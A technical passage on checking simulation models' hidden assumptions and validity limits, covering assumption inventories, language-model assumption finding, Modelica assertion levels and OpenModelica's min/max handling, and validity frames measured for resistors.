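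In a follow-up paper, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) found that shared frameworks and standards had prevented some mismatches, but that documentation of software architecture "remains impoverished at best". They also point out that developers can spot a mismatch fairly easily once the system is running. Mismatches in physical models are often harder to spot. The model of the steel ball quenched in water, for example, produces a smooth, plausible cooling curve with the wrong temperatures.

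Experts who examine a failed simulation can identify assumptions they would not have listed unprompted. *WhatIf* (2026) reports this from policy simulations in which language models play the people. Experts who could question the simulated people and trace an unexpected outcome to its causes were able to explain which assumptions about behaviour they disagreed with.

### Starting from an inventory

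King returned to the falling body with a more systematic method, which has four steps:

1. Capture the assumptions behind each component.
2. Encode them in a formal language.
3. Compare the lists of the components to be joined.
4. Have someone judge and resolve any conflicts.

For the first step, King listed forces systematically instead of asking people what came to mind. The starting equation adds up 20 forces, including friction, magnetism and the effects of a rotating Earth. King then kept each force or set it to zero, and recorded why. The drag from shock waves, for instance, can be set to zero if the speed stays below 0.8 times the speed of sound. Only gravity, buoyancy and two kinds of drag remain, and these are the forces in the contest model. They have assumptions of their own. Writing gravity as m·g requires seven, including that the sphere falls a distance much shorter than the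 Earth's radius.

The inventory includes electric and magnetic forces. King notes that none of the contestants had mentioned them. The list of 29 excludes them indirectly, because it states that the sphere interacts with the fluid only through buoyancy and drag and with the Earth only through gravity. But an engineer modelling a charged droplet could easily miss the implication.

Each entry in the encoded lists records whether a component uses, requires, ignores or denies something. King's program raises an alert if, say, one component requires wind to affect the body and the other ignores wind. It gave the expected result in nine small tests with coloured objects, and King then used it to compare the falling body with versions set on the Moon and in orbit. The program recognises only exact matches, so both developers have to use the same vocabulary. King cautioned that the method had worked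 only on simple problems and that no independent experts had checked the definitions.

If neither list mentions an effect, the program treats this as agreement, so it cannot find an assumption that both developers overlooked. Inventories can have gaps too. Neither King's inventory nor the list of 29 includes the Basset force, which also acts on a sphere accelerating through a viscous fluid and depends on the sphere's past acceleration. This force is negligible for a steel ball in air but can matter for a light bead in water. An inventory still seems better than relying on memory, because the developer must decide on every item, and others can reuse the inventory and add to it.

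### Asking a language model

Prompting a language model could expose a developer's assumptions much as a newcomer's questions would, with little effort. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) prompts a model to list every design decision that the user did not request in a piece of generated code, with at least one realistic alternative for each. The same prompt could be adapted to component models. For the heat capacity, the list might include the decision to keep C constant, with the alternative of letting it vary with temperature.

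Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, built a system that looks for unstated assumptions in written software requirements, such as a demand that software respond "quickly". They also published a set of 312 requirements in which people had marked 847 assumptions. In their evaluation, 81 percent of the assumptions that the system reported were correct, and it found 78 percent of the assumptions on a reference list made by people. The second figure therefore leaves out any assumptions that those people missed.

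The thoroughness of an analysis can depend heavily on which model performs it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared models from five vendors on a standard hazard analysis of hardware systems and found that their thoroughness varied more than threefold.

*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses matched problems in which changing one sentence takes a standard physics formula outside its valid range. In one case, a falling sphere is so small that the gas no longer acts on it as a continuous fluid, and the standard formula gives a settling speed of 4.16 micrometres per second instead of the correct 7.16. Across 72 such cases, 16 configurations of open models were 13 to 57 percentage points less accurate outside the valid range than inside it. When asked directly whether the standard formula applied, models identified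 it as invalid in only 1.6 to 18.1 percent of the problems where it was.

Recognising that a formula was out of range did not always help. In another test, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected the standard formula in 32 percent of the problems outside its range. About half of the model's wrong answers matched the standard formula's result, whether or not it had rejected the formula. Supplying the correct formula raised its accuracy from 23 to 97 percent on 17 of the cases. With a handbook of 60 formulas that included the correct one, it reached only 54 percent.

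With extended reasoning on, every frontier model that Ran and colleagues tested did far better, scoring 97 to 99 percent on 46 related textbook problems. These models can evidently handle a change of conditions when it is stated in the problem, but the falling-body contestants had to think of the conditions themselves.

Spiegel and colleagues proposed their model as a test for any method that supports reuse, arguing that a method has doubtful value if it cannot efficiently recover the 29 constraints. Giving a language model the same description and counting the constraints it finds would be easy, but a newly written component would make a fairer test because the answers have been public since 2005 and may be in the language model's training data.

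## How Modelica checks limits during a simulation

A developer who has identified an assumption can write it as a one-line assertion if the simulation has a variable to test it with. Modelica's assert statement takes a condition, a message and a level, which is either *error* (the default) or *warning*. The statement has no effect while the condition is true.

The Modelica Association's specification illustrates both levels with a fluid model based on a fitted polynomial. The model is accurate between 250 and 400 K, and its results are still reasonable between 200 and 500 K. With different messages, the two checks look like this:

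```
assert(T > 250 and T < 400, "Reduced accuracy", AssertionLevel.warning);
assert(T > 200 and T < 500, "Fluid model unusable");
```

At 300 K, both conditions hold. At 420 K, the first one fails, so the simulator prints a warning and continues. At 520 K, the second one fails too, which is an error. The specification recommends that tools also print the failed condition and the values of its variables, so a user would see that T was 420 K but not how inaccurate the model is at that temperature.

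### Errors and retries

A failed error-level assertion does not always end the run. Under the specification, the simulator abandons its current evaluation of the equations but may try another, for instance with a shorter time step. Solvers evaluate the equations at many trial values that never appear in the results, and some of these can be outside a limit even when the solution is within it.

Suppose a body containing this fluid is at 480 K and warms towards 498 K according to dT/dt = 498 − T, with time in seconds. The simplest numerical method estimates the temperature change by multiplying the current rate, 18 K per second, by the step length. A two-second step gives 516 K, so the second assertion fails and the solver discards the step. A half-second step gives 489 K, which passes. The exact solution never exceeds 498 K, and the run finishes without an error. If the body were warming towards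 520 K instead, the exact solution would cross the 500 K limit after about 0.7 seconds. No step length could avoid that, so the simulator would eventually stop and print the message.

Solvers also try out values when solving several equations together. Casella's OpenModelica bug report, *Initialization failures due to min/max and assert() violations*, includes a log of this for a network of pipes. One equation raised a number to the power 1.5, which has no real result for a negative number. OpenModelica rejected −27.8, then −18.0, then −11.6, and after ten attempts the solver had reached −0.06. The run later crashed after many more such failures, so retrying does not always work. The log includes advice to give the solver better starting values.

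Error level suits limits beyond which an equation has no meaningful answer. The specification's example is a function for the temperature of a saturated liquid, which cannot be called with a pressure below the triple point. The specification also gives a failed assertion priority over a normal finish, so a simulation that reaches its stop time still counts as failed if an error-level assertion fails in the final evaluation.

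### Warnings and the excursions they miss

At warning level, the simulator completes the evaluation and continues. The specification requires that the check not influence the model's behaviour. Normally, when a comparison such as T < 400 changes from true to false, a Modelica simulator halts, finds the moment of the change and restarts from there. These stops can slightly alter the results, so the tool has to suppress them for warnings. The specification suggests that the tool could test the condition only after the solver has accepted a step.

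A brief excursion can then fall between two checks. Suppose the fluid's temperature peaks at 401 K and is 401 − 4s² K at s seconds before or after the peak. The fluid is above 400 K for one second. If the solver accepts steps 0.6 seconds before and after the peak, the temperature is 399.6 K both times and no warning appears. Many solvers can follow a curve this smooth accurately without taking shorter steps.

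Missing an overshoot of 1 K hardly matters in this example. Sharper peaks usually force the solver to take shorter steps, so it is less likely to miss them. However, solvers adjust their steps to control the error in the variables they integrate over time, such as temperature. A quantity calculated from those variables, such as power loss, could have a short, much higher peak between steps.

The specification also recommends that tools report a warning only once when the condition becomes false, and report again when it becomes true. This keeps the log short and shows when the violation started and ended. The user has to plot the temperature to find out how far it went past the limit.

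Because a warning cannot affect the simulation, it is difficult to test whether a tool issues one. OpenModelica's compliance test *ModelicaCompliance.Equations.Assert.AssertWarning* can check only that the assertion doesn't abort the run, according to its documentation. A tool that never printed a warning would pass. A tool can also fail by stopping at a warning-level assertion. Pinqui, in *Assertion level and SystemModeler*, reported that Wolfram's simulator did this, and a reply confirmed it for version 4.0.1 and promised a fix in the next release.

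Library authors choose the assertion level according to what they think a violation means. A component described in OpenModelica's *Check the validity of temperature data* stops the simulation if a temperature leaves a range that the user sets. Another, in OpenModelica's *Buildings.Fluid.CHPs.BaseClasses.AssertWaterTemperature*, only warns when the water leaving a combined heat and power unit is hotter than the manufacturer allows. This limit applies to the hardware, so the equations may still be accurate above it, but the simulated unit continues to run when a real one might have shut down or been damaged.

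### Limits attached to a variable

Modelica authors can also set limits where they declare a variable. For example, *Real x(min = 0)* declares a number that should never be negative. Library authors often put such limits into shared types, so that every component with a density or a mass fraction gets them automatically. If nobody sets the min and max attributes, they default to the smallest and largest numbers the computer can represent, so they have no practical effect.

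The Modelica Association defines the min and max attributes through an assertion in the built-in type for real numbers, which requires the value to be between them. The assertion specifies no level, so any violation is an error. The limits can also affect where the solver starts. If a variable needs a starting value and has none, the tool uses the number closest to zero within the limits, so a temperature with a minimum of 250 K starts at 250 K.

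OpenModelica treats violations of these limits more leniently than the specification does. Casella, in *OMC accepts invalid nonlinear system solutions*, demonstrated this with a model of two equations:

0 = 10⁻⁶·x + sin(x + 0.5)

dy/dt = x

The declaration of x sets min = 0. The first equation has several solutions, including x = −0.5, which is below this limit, and x = π − 0.5 (about 2.64), which is within it. OpenModelica solved the equation with Newton's method, which follows the tangent of a curve to the point where it crosses zero and repeats from there. Starting from zero, the first step leads to −0.546 and the second to almost exactly −0.5.

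OpenModelica reported that initialisation had finished successfully, then printed a warning that x was below its minimum. It ran the simulation anyway and reported that this had also finished successfully. Because x determines how fast y changes, the simulation gives y = −0.5 after one second, whereas the valid solution gives 2.64. A user who read only the final message would have no reason to suspect a problem.

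Casella argued that a violation should be an error by default, with a setting to downgrade it temporarily for old models whose limits were wrong. The developer Willi Braun instead added a compiler flag, warnMinMax, that makes these violations warnings. It is on by default, so users who want the behaviour in the specification have to turn it off. The developers then closed the ticket as fixed.

With the flag off, OpenModelica no longer returned the wrong answer, but it still did not find the right one. Casella had a second version of the test that used homotopy, where the author supplies a simpler equation and the solver gradually changes it into the real one, following the solution as it moves. The simpler equation was x − 2.65 = 0, which starts the solver close to 2.64. But OpenModelica first tried to solve the real equation directly, found −0.5, and stopped with an error without trying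 homotopy.

Casella reported this as a separate bug, which the developers later marked as fixed for version 1.16.0. He favoured using homotopy first whenever a model contains it, because a direct attempt can reach the wrong solution. The developers of Dymola, a commercial Modelica tool, had chosen to try the direct method first to avoid slowing down existing models. Andreas Heuermann, who worked on the fix, found that using homotopy first helped some test models but caused a few others to fail.

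Casella's related bug report, *OMC accepts invalid values of parameters*, describes a parameter with a minimum of 2 and a value of 1. OpenModelica simulated the model with only a warning, although a tool could easily refuse to start because both numbers are known before the simulation begins. Casella closed the report because the flag now existed. In an archived OpenModelica forum thread, *When variable value bounds (min/max) are enforced*, a user was surprised that neither the parameter dialog box nor the model-checking command enforced the limits.

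The default has not changed since. OpenModelica's user's guide lists warnMinMax as on, and the project's test logs contain many of the resulting warnings. In one older log, a wheel in a Standard Library example has a radius of −0.05, and OpenModelica reports successful initialisation on the next line. In another log, *Physiolibrary Physiolibrary.Organs.Lungs.Examples.MeanLungsTest*, a lung model has a mass fraction of 100, although no mass fraction can exceed 1.

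Other violations are harmless. In OpenModelica's log of a building simulation, *Buildings latest Buildings.DHC.Plants.Combined.Validation.AllElectricCWStorage*, a pump's control signal fell below its minimum of zero by about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The same log lists a valve signal of 1 as above its maximum of 1, presumably because the excess was too small to print. If these violations were errors, rounding with no physical meaning might force the solver to retry or stop.

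This is a reasonable argument for OpenModelica's default, but the default treats a mass fraction of 100 the same as a rounding error. A small margin around each limit would separate the two. Until a tool has one, a library author who needs a limit enforced can write a separate error-level assertion. In one of the tests Casella cites, an assertion with the message "Wrong solution selected" stopped the run, even though min and max violations only produced warnings.

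### The resistor's temperature check

The Standard Library's resistor has an explicit assertion, which applies to its temperature law. The condition is

1 + α·(T − T_ref) ≥ eps

where eps is a tiny positive number, about 10⁻¹⁵. The left-hand side is the factor by which the component multiplies the resistance R. The component's documentation page from OpenModelica describes the temperature law but doesn't mention this check, so users are likely to learn about it from the source code or from an error message.

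JuliaHub, which develops the modelling language Dyad, has carried the check over to its own components. Its *Analog.Basic.VariableResistor* contains the same condition, with 10⁻¹⁵ written out as a number, and the message "Temperature outside scope of model!" The check covers much less than the range in which the model is valid, although the message suggests that it covers that whole range.

For a copper winding with α = 0.004 per degree and T_ref = 300.15 K, the factor reaches zero at 50.15 K (−223 °C), so the assertion fails only below about 50 K. At 51 K it still passes and the simulator prints no message, although the simulated resistance is too low by a factor of about nine. A winding with a resistance of 100 ohms at 27 °C has 0.34 ohms in the simulation, while a real winding of pure copper would have roughly 3 ohms, because the resistance of copper stops falling linearly as it gets very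 cold.

The assertion sets no upper temperature limit when α is positive. At 1,000 °C, the component calculates a resistance of 489 ohms for the same winding, although the wire's insulation would have burned away at a much lower temperature. The assertion is meant to prevent a zero or negative factor, not to test accuracy. Such a factor could make the equations unsolvable or turn the resistor into a source of energy.

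The limiting temperature, T_ref − 1/α, is below absolute zero when α is positive and less than about 0.0033 per degree. The assertion can therefore never fail for parts in roughly the lower half of the catalogue range that the Modelica Association gives. It also cannot fail at the default setting of α = 0, because the factor is then always 1. A negative α sets an upper limit instead, which is 277 °C for α = −0.004.

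A much tighter limit would not have suited everyone. With α left at zero and a tolerance of 5 percent, the copper winding has to stay within 12.5 degrees of the reference temperature. The same calculation would let a precision resistor deviate by 1,000 degrees, but some other limit would apply first.

### Other tools and exported units

Simscape is a physical modelling tool from MathWorks, and its components work much like Modelica's. MathWorks' *Programming Run-Time Errors and Warnings* gives an example of a variable resistor with an assertion that R must not be negative, whereas Modelica's resistor allows negative values. If R becomes negative, the Simscape simulation stops, and the error message includes the time, the block and the line of code. An engineer who moves a circuit containing a negative resistance from Modelica to this Simscape component would therefore get an error, although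 both resistors use the same equation, v = R·i.

Whoever writes a Simscape component can also set an assertion to warn or to do nothing. PLECS, a simulator for power electronics, lets the user decide whether a failed assertion stops the run, pauses it, prints a warning or has no effect. This helps while someone is still building a model and its values are temporarily unrealistic. But two engineers can run the same model with the same inputs and get different messages, so a statement that a simulation ran "without errors" is incomplete without the assertion settings.

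In MathWorks' Simulink, which represents systems as block diagrams, one setting controls how the whole model responds to an out-of-range signal. MathWorks' *Simulation range checking* states that when a model contains another model running in accelerator mode, which makes simulations faster, Simulink checks only the signals that enter and leave the inner model at its top level. Signals further inside the inner model are therefore not range-checked in this mode.

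Engineers often exchange models as functional mock-up units, or FMUs, which package a model's equations as a compiled program that other tools can run. Modelica's assertions can become part of that program, but their effect depends largely on the receiving tool. Under the standard for FMUs, each call to the program returns a status, such as success, warning or error. One status means that the receiving tool should try again with a shorter step. The program sends the text of any message to a logging function that the receiving tool supplies, and the tool can hide that text from the user.

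OpenModelica's tests include models exported as FMUs and run in FMPy, an open-source program for simulating them. OpenModelica's *Buildings 11 Buildings.DHC.Plants.Steam.BaseClasses.Examples.ControlVolumeEvaporation* records a density of −0.192 kilograms per cubic metre at time zero in a model from a steam plant. The permitted range is 0 to 100,000, and the upper limit is more than four times the density of osmium, the densest element. The range check still worked after export, but it only produced a warning about the impossible value.

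A second exported model, in OpenModelica's *ThermofluidStream dev ThermofluidStream.Idealized.Examples.ClausiusRankine.Step4Sink m*, has a minimum-pressure setting of 100 pascals, below the permitted minimum of 611.657 pascals, the triple-point pressure of water. The specification recommends an error when this kind of limit is violated, but OpenModelica again produced a warning.

Both tests used a type of unit that contains only the equations, while the receiving tool supplies the solver. Any retry after a failed assertion therefore depends on a solver that the model's author did not choose. The receiving engineer also cannot use warnMinMax to change how strictly the unit treats min and max violations, because OpenModelica applies that flag when it compiles the model. Before exporting a unit for others to use, it is a good idea to turn the flag off and find out which violations remain.

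### What an assertion cannot express

An assertion can compare only quantities that the simulation contains, so a resistor without lead inductance cannot warn about lead inductance. Some limits that a library component cannot check by itself can still go into the user's own model, where more information is available. A user who has left α at zero and needs the copper winding's voltage to within 5 percent could write:

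```
assert(abs(winding.T_heatPort - 300.15) < 12.5, "Resistance off by over 5%",
       AssertionLevel.warning);
```

This works because the resistor makes its temperature available to the surrounding model. The check is useful only if the winding's heat port is connected to a thermal model, since otherwise the temperature is fixed and the result never changes. The tolerance appears only in the message, and the simulator cannot check that 12.5 degrees corresponds to 5 percent.

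The user's model can also test assumptions about neighbouring components. For the steel ball with a radius of 1 centimetre, the Biot number reaches 0.1 when the convection element's conductance Gc is about 1.9 watts per degree. An assertion that Gc stays below 1.9 would warn the user when one temperature is no longer enough for the whole ball. If someone later changes the ball to stainless steel, the correct limit falls to about 0.6, but the assertion would still use 1.9 and would pass in cases where it should fail. Calculating the limit from the ball's size and conductivity would prevent this, but the user would have to enter both as parameters.

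An assertion tests its condition at a single moment, but many limits depend on duration. A motor winding may survive 150 °C for a minute but not for a day. To check such a limit, the modeler has to add a variable that accumulates the time spent above a given temperature and write an assertion about that variable. This takes more work than checking a fixed temperature limit and requires data on how the insulation ages.

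An assertion also does not depend on what the user wants to know. For the 50-ohm resistor with lead inductance, a frequency limit strict enough for the timing of the voltage would give needless warnings to users who care only about the voltage's magnitude. An author could add a parameter for selecting the property of interest and write a separate limit for each, but would have to anticipate the properties.

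When a log contains no messages, either every limit held or the components had no limits to check. The results file looks the same in both cases, and a curve calculated outside a limit is unmarked unless the author has marked it. The condition T < 400 also does not show the measurements it was based on. A user who needs to work at 410 K, or who can accept only half the usual error, cannot tell from the code whether 400 was the highest temperature anyone tested or the point where the model became inaccurate.

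## How a validity frame is defined and measured

A *validity frame* records which property a model represents accurately, under what conditions and to what tolerance. Unlike an assertion, it includes the measurements that support these limits. The idea grew out of the *experimental frame*, which the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler introduced in the early 1980s.

### From experimental frames to validity frames

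An experimental frame specifies the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) explains that these conditions depend on the purpose of the study, using forest fires as an example. A crew fighting a fire enters the current wind, fuel and terrain into a model, and needs a detailed map of where the fire will be in five hours. A planner choosing where to cut firebreaks runs a coarser model through many combinations of lightning, wind and rain, and may only need to know whether the fire reaches the houses.

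*Formal Compatibility of Experimental Frame Concept and Finite and Deterministic DEVS Model* (Foures, Albert and Nkesta, 2012) describes the frame's three parts. A generator supplies the inputs, an acceptor monitors whether the intended conditions hold, and a transducer observes and analyses the outputs. For a resistor, the generator could be an adjustable voltage source, the transducer an ammeter, and the acceptor a thermometer check that rejects any run in which the air drifts away from 50 °C. Because all three parts have software equivalents, an engineer can apply the same frame to the real resistor and to its model.

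A model must accept the inputs and produce the outputs that a frame specifies before anyone can compare its results with the system's. Zeigler and Sarjoughian call this *accommodation*, a much weaker requirement than validity. An ideal resistor model accommodates a frame with a 100-megahertz signal because it accepts the voltage and returns a current, but the current's timing may still be wrong. A model is valid in a frame only if its behaviour agrees with the system's within an acceptable tolerance.

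An experimental frame describes conditions but doesn't specify which models are valid in them. In *The experiment model and validity frame in M&S*, Denil, Klikovits and colleagues (2017) attached this information to the model. In *Validity Frame Concept as Effort-Cutting Technique within the Verification and Validation*, Van Acker, Oakes and colleagues (2020) credit them with proposing the validity frame, as the experimental context in which a model gives predictable results. The 2017 version focused on storing what an engineer needs to repeat a real experiment in simulation, to test or calibrate a model.

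*Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* (Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) turns the validity frame into a practical method. Its frame contains the properties of interest, the influencing factors, the experiments and a procedure for comparing the results. The engineer uses these to derive validity conditions, such as a maximum voltage at a given temperature. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (Biglari and Denil, 2023) defines the frame as a formal structure with eight elements, including the simulator or hardware that runs the model. This version also allows influencing factors that are not physical quantities. In the paper's model of motorway traffic, the factor is whether another car's indicator is blinking.

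These versions differ in what they include. The survey *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025) calls Zeigler's original notion vague and credits recent work with clarifying it. But *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) calls the literature "highly ad-hoc". It defines a validity frame as the collection of experimental frames in which a model validly represents its system. This definition is simpler than a package of eight elements, and the data and procedures can be stored alongside the frame as evidence.

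### The definition as a set of conditions

Let c stand for one complete set of conditions, such as a temperature, a voltage and a frequency. Under those conditions, the real system S has a measured value p_S(c) for the property of interest, and the model M gives a simulated value p_M(c). A distance function d turns the difference between them into a single number that is never negative, and ε is the tolerance. The validity frame F is then

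F = { c : d(p_S(c), p_M(c)) ≤ ε }

or, in words, every set of conditions in which the distance is within the tolerance.

Take the copper winding with 100 ohms at 27 °C and a model that ignores temperature. The property is the voltage, the distance is the difference in volts and the tolerance is 0.5 volts. If the winding is ΔT degrees away from 27 °C and carries a current I, the real voltage is 100·I·(1 + 0.004·ΔT) and the simulated voltage is 100·I. The frame therefore contains every combination that satisfies

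0.4·I·|ΔT| ≤ 0.5

The temperature may differ from the reference by up to 125 degrees at 0.01 ampere, 12.5 degrees at 0.1 ampere and 6.25 degrees at 0.2 ampere. If the engineer instead measures distance as a percentage of the simulated voltage, with a tolerance of 5 percent, the current cancels out and the limit is 12.5 degrees at every current. The shape of the frame therefore depends on how distance is measured, even for the same model and winding.

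The distance function also matters when results vary over time, because it has to reduce two curves to one number. An average can hide errors that cancel. If the winding spends half its time at 17 °C and half at 37 °C with a constant current, the simulated voltage is 4% too high in the cold half and 4% too low in the warm half, but its average is correct. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) addresses this by validating a simulation separately for different states of the system, which is more thorough than checking overall agreement.

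The definition assumes that c includes everything that noticeably affects the result. Otherwise two experiments with the same recorded conditions can give different measurements, one within the tolerance and one outside it. Mittal and colleagues use *definitional uncertainty*, a term from the science of measurement, for uncertainty that comes from an incomplete description of what someone is measuring. Their examples for a resistor include poor electrical grounding in the laboratory and a strong electromagnetic field nearby, and a more precise ammeter would not help with either.

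### Two measurements of a resistor's range

To measure a frame, an engineer chooses the property, the influencing factors, the distance function and the tolerance, then runs an experiment on the real part and a matching simulation. The engineer calculates the distance between the results, compares it with the tolerance and repeats this under other conditions. Finally, the engineer infers a region from the individual results. Mittal and colleagues add a first step, checking whether the engineer can already answer the question from stored experiments.

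Van Mierlo and colleagues measured the range of voltages over which a resistor model based on Ohm's law is valid. They connected a resistor to a constant voltage source, held the surrounding air at 50 °C and measured the current at different voltages. Their model had a nominal resistance of 250 ohms, adjusted for the air temperature but not for the heat that the resistor itself produces. The measured current stayed close to the model's straight line at low voltages but departed from it at higher voltages. They concluded that the model was valid from 0 to 48.1 volts.

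The paper gives two tolerances for this result, 0.1 ampere and 0.001 ampere. The smaller one must be correct, because the plot of the model's error, which covers voltages up to 100, has a scale that ends at 0.018 ampere. With a tolerance of 0.1 ampere, the model would have passed at every voltage plotted. A tolerance of 0.001 ampere is about half a percent of the current at 48.1 volts and about 5 percent at 5 volts, so it is ten times looser relative to the current at the lower voltage.

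The maximum of 48.1 volts applies only to air at 50 °C. When Van Mierlo and colleagues repeated the sweep at other temperatures, the maximum voltage changed linearly with temperature. It also fell quickly as the signal's frequency rose towards 10 megahertz. A library that stored "0 to 48.1 volts" as its resistor's range would mislead anyone working at a different temperature or frequency.

The measured validity range also depends on when the current is read, because a resistor takes time to warm up. Van Mierlo and colleagues compared Ohm's law with a more detailed model that includes this heating. In a ten-second simulation, the current in the simple model stayed just below 0.39 ampere, while in the detailed model it fell and settled just below 0.365 ampere. An engineer who reads the ammeter immediately after switching on would therefore find a wider validity range than one who waits.

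Measuring instruments can also affect the result. Mittal, Vangheluwe and Blouin (2026), in *A Framework for Managing Conceptual Traceability in Simulation Experiments*, treat the system and its attached instruments as one "instrumented system", so that engineers describe this effect explicitly. A 1-ohm ammeter in series with a 250-ohm resistor at 48.1 volts would lower the current by almost 0.0008 ampere, which is more than three quarters of the tolerance, so the simulation needs to include the ammeter.

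Mittal and colleagues (2023) compared a real resistor with two models, one with constant resistance and one using the same linear temperature law as the Modelica library. They calculated the resistance, which was the property of interest, by dividing voltage by current, and measured the resistor's temperature with an infrared camera. They tested five temperatures with a tolerance of 0.1 ohm, which they called "very naive" and chose only to demonstrate the method. The temperature-dependent model passed at all five temperatures, while the constant model failed only at 180 °C.

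From these results they inferred a range of 31 to 144 °C for the constant model and 31 to 180 °C for the temperature-dependent one. They also describe 180 °C as the temperature of the operating environment, although the camera was pointed at the resistor. A user needs to know which temperature they meant, because a resistor carrying current is warmer than the air around it.

Mittal and colleagues have separate names for the conditions an engineer has tested and the ones an engineer infers:

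| Frame | What it contains | Constant model | Temperature-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete validity frame | Tested conditions in which the model passed | Four temperatures from 31 to 144 °C | Five temperatures from 31 to 180 °C |
| Concrete invalidity frame | Tested conditions in which the model failed | 180 °C | None |
| Inferred validity frame | The region estimated from the tests | 31 to 144 °C | 31 to 180 °C |
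| Abstract validity frame | All conditions in which the model is valid, tested or not | Unknown | Unknown |

The abstract frame is the set F in the definition. It usually contains infinitely many conditions, so nobody can measure all of it. The engineer instead tries to infer a region as close to F as possible.

Mittal and colleagues found no earlier mention of an invalidity frame, but its record of failures helps distinguish the limits of a model's accuracy from the limits of testing. The temperature-dependent model's upper limit of 180 °C is only the highest temperature they tested, and the model may be accurate well beyond it. Similarly, the lower limit of 31 °C for both models is only the lowest temperature tested. The constant model, however, failed at 180 °C, so it stops being accurate somewhere between that temperature and its upper limit of 144 °C. A test at 162 °C would halve this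 gap, and two more tests, each halving what remains, would narrow it to 4.5 degrees.

The framework also stores each distance along with whether the model passed. A user with a tolerance of 0.05 ohm can therefore reclassify the same five results without repeating any measurements.

### The conditions between the tests

Inferring a region means predicting that the model will also pass under untested conditions. Zeigler and Sarjoughian distinguish *replicative validity*, which is agreement within the frame's experiments, from *predictive validity*, which also covers behaviour not yet observed. Mittal and colleagues assume that a model is valid everywhere between two tested conditions in which it passed. This assumption can fail even for a very simple component.

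The Pt100 is a common industrial thermometer made from a platinum resistor. Its resistance is 100.00 ohms at 0 °C, 119.40 at 50 °C and 138.51 at 100 °C. Suppose an engineer models this resistance with a straight line through the values at 0 and 100 °C. If the engineer tests the model only at those two temperatures, both errors are zero and the inferred range is 0 to 100 °C. But at 50 °C the line gives 119.25 ohms, an error of 0.14, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1 that Mittal and colleagues used. The model fails from about 22 to 78 °C, more than half of the inferred range.

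The error in this example changes smoothly, so smoothness is not enough to justify the inference. The engineer also needs a limit on how fast the error can change. Suppose it changes by at most L per degree, and two tests h degrees apart found errors of e₁ and e₂. Then the error between them can be no larger than

(e₁ + e₂ + L·h)/2

For the thermometer, L is about 0.0058 ohm per degree, so the error could be as large as 0.29 ohm. The engineer would know from this that two tests were too few. But L has to come from physics or a more detailed model. Malak and Paredis point out more generally that no finite set of measurements can prove a continuous relationship without an extra assumption.

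Sometimes physics provides a simpler rule. If a resistor follows the linear temperature law, the error of a constant model grows steadily as the temperature moves away from the reference, so a constant model that passes at 144 °C also passes at every temperature between the reference and 144 °C. This supports the range that Mittal and colleagues inferred for their constant model. For their temperature-dependent model, a pass at one temperature doesn't guarantee a pass at those closer to the reference, because its errors come from effects that the linear law leaves out, as with the Pt100.

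*Reasonable Experiments in Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Cederbladh, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) uses rules of this kind to decide whether an engineer needs a new experiment. If a train travelling at a given speed has stopped within a certain distance, it will also stop within any longer distance when travelling at a lower speed. The software can therefore use the old result to answer whether the train will stop in the second case.

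The rule in their simplified train example is wrong, though. In their formula, the braking distance gets shorter as the train gets heavier, because the formula treats the braking force as the deceleration without dividing it by the mass. On level track, ignoring friction, a 100-tonne train travelling at 20 metres per second with a braking force of 100 kilonewtons stops in 200 metres, and a 200-tonne train with the same speed and braking force needs 400. Software that relied on the formula could infer from a test of an empty train that a loaded one would stop just as soon.

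### Several conditions at once

Testing a model at five temperatures takes five experiments. Testing every combination of five temperatures and five voltages takes 25, and six influencing factors with five values each take 15,625. At ten minutes per experiment, that is more than three months of continuous work. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "validity domain" for a similar idea in tests of self-driving cars. It lists the effort that high dimensionality requires among the difficulties of its approach.

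Engineers can save time by varying one factor while holding the others constant, which takes about 30 experiments for six factors, but this misses errors that appear only when factors change together. For the copper winding with a tolerance of 0.5 volts, a temperature sweep at 0.1 ampere gives a limit of 12.5 degrees from the reference, and a current sweep at 5 degrees from the reference gives a limit of 0.25 ampere. If a library combines these limits into one rectangular range, the range includes a winding at 12.5 degrees from the reference and 0.25 ampere, where the error is 1.25 volts. Van Mierlo and colleagues likewise plotted the effects of temperature and frequency separately, so a user with a hot resistor and a high-frequency signal cannot simply apply both limits.

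The developer can also run fewer experiments by leaving out factors that hardly matter. Malak and Paredis argue that only a handful of variables usually have a significant effect, so the developer can leave the rest unbounded. But the developer may not think of every factor that does matter, as the falling-body contest showed.

An engineer can also use physics to combine several factors into one. For the quenched steel ball, testing every combination of five sizes, five conductivities and five heat transfer coefficients would take 125 experiments. The Biot number combines all three factors, so the engineer can test a few values of it instead.

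If the system is already in service, the engineer may not be able to choose the conditions. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) considers models that engineers keep up to date alongside a running machine, and assumes that the engineers can use only data from the machine's normal operation. If a pump always runs between 40 and 60 °C, they can then test its model thoroughly in that range but not for a cold start.

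### Degrees of validity

A pass-or-fail frame puts 48.0 volts and 48.2 volts on opposite sides of the limit, although the model's error is nearly the same at both. Van Mierlo and colleagues therefore also store the error at each voltage. They suggest that the range has some "stretch" if the error grows slowly beyond the limit, depending on the application and whether safety is at stake.

The error bound that Malak and Paredis want developers to publish goes further, because it leaves the tolerance entirely to the user. The bound applies within a *context*, usually an interval for each relevant quantity, and the user first checks that the planned use fits inside every interval. The example they work through is a steel beam that a force F stretches lengthwise:

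ΔL = F·L₀/(E·A₀)

Here ΔL is the extension, L₀ is the original length, A₀ is the cross-sectional area and E is the stiffness of the steel. The formula leaves out thermal expansion and uses an approximate definition of strain. Malak and Paredis estimated the resulting error by comparing the formula with a more detailed one that corrects both. They published an error bound of 0.24 millimetres for beams between 0.5 and 1 metre long, temperatures from 290 to 350 K and forces from 100 to 1,000 kilonewtons. A user who needed the extension to within 0.5 millimetres could accept the model.

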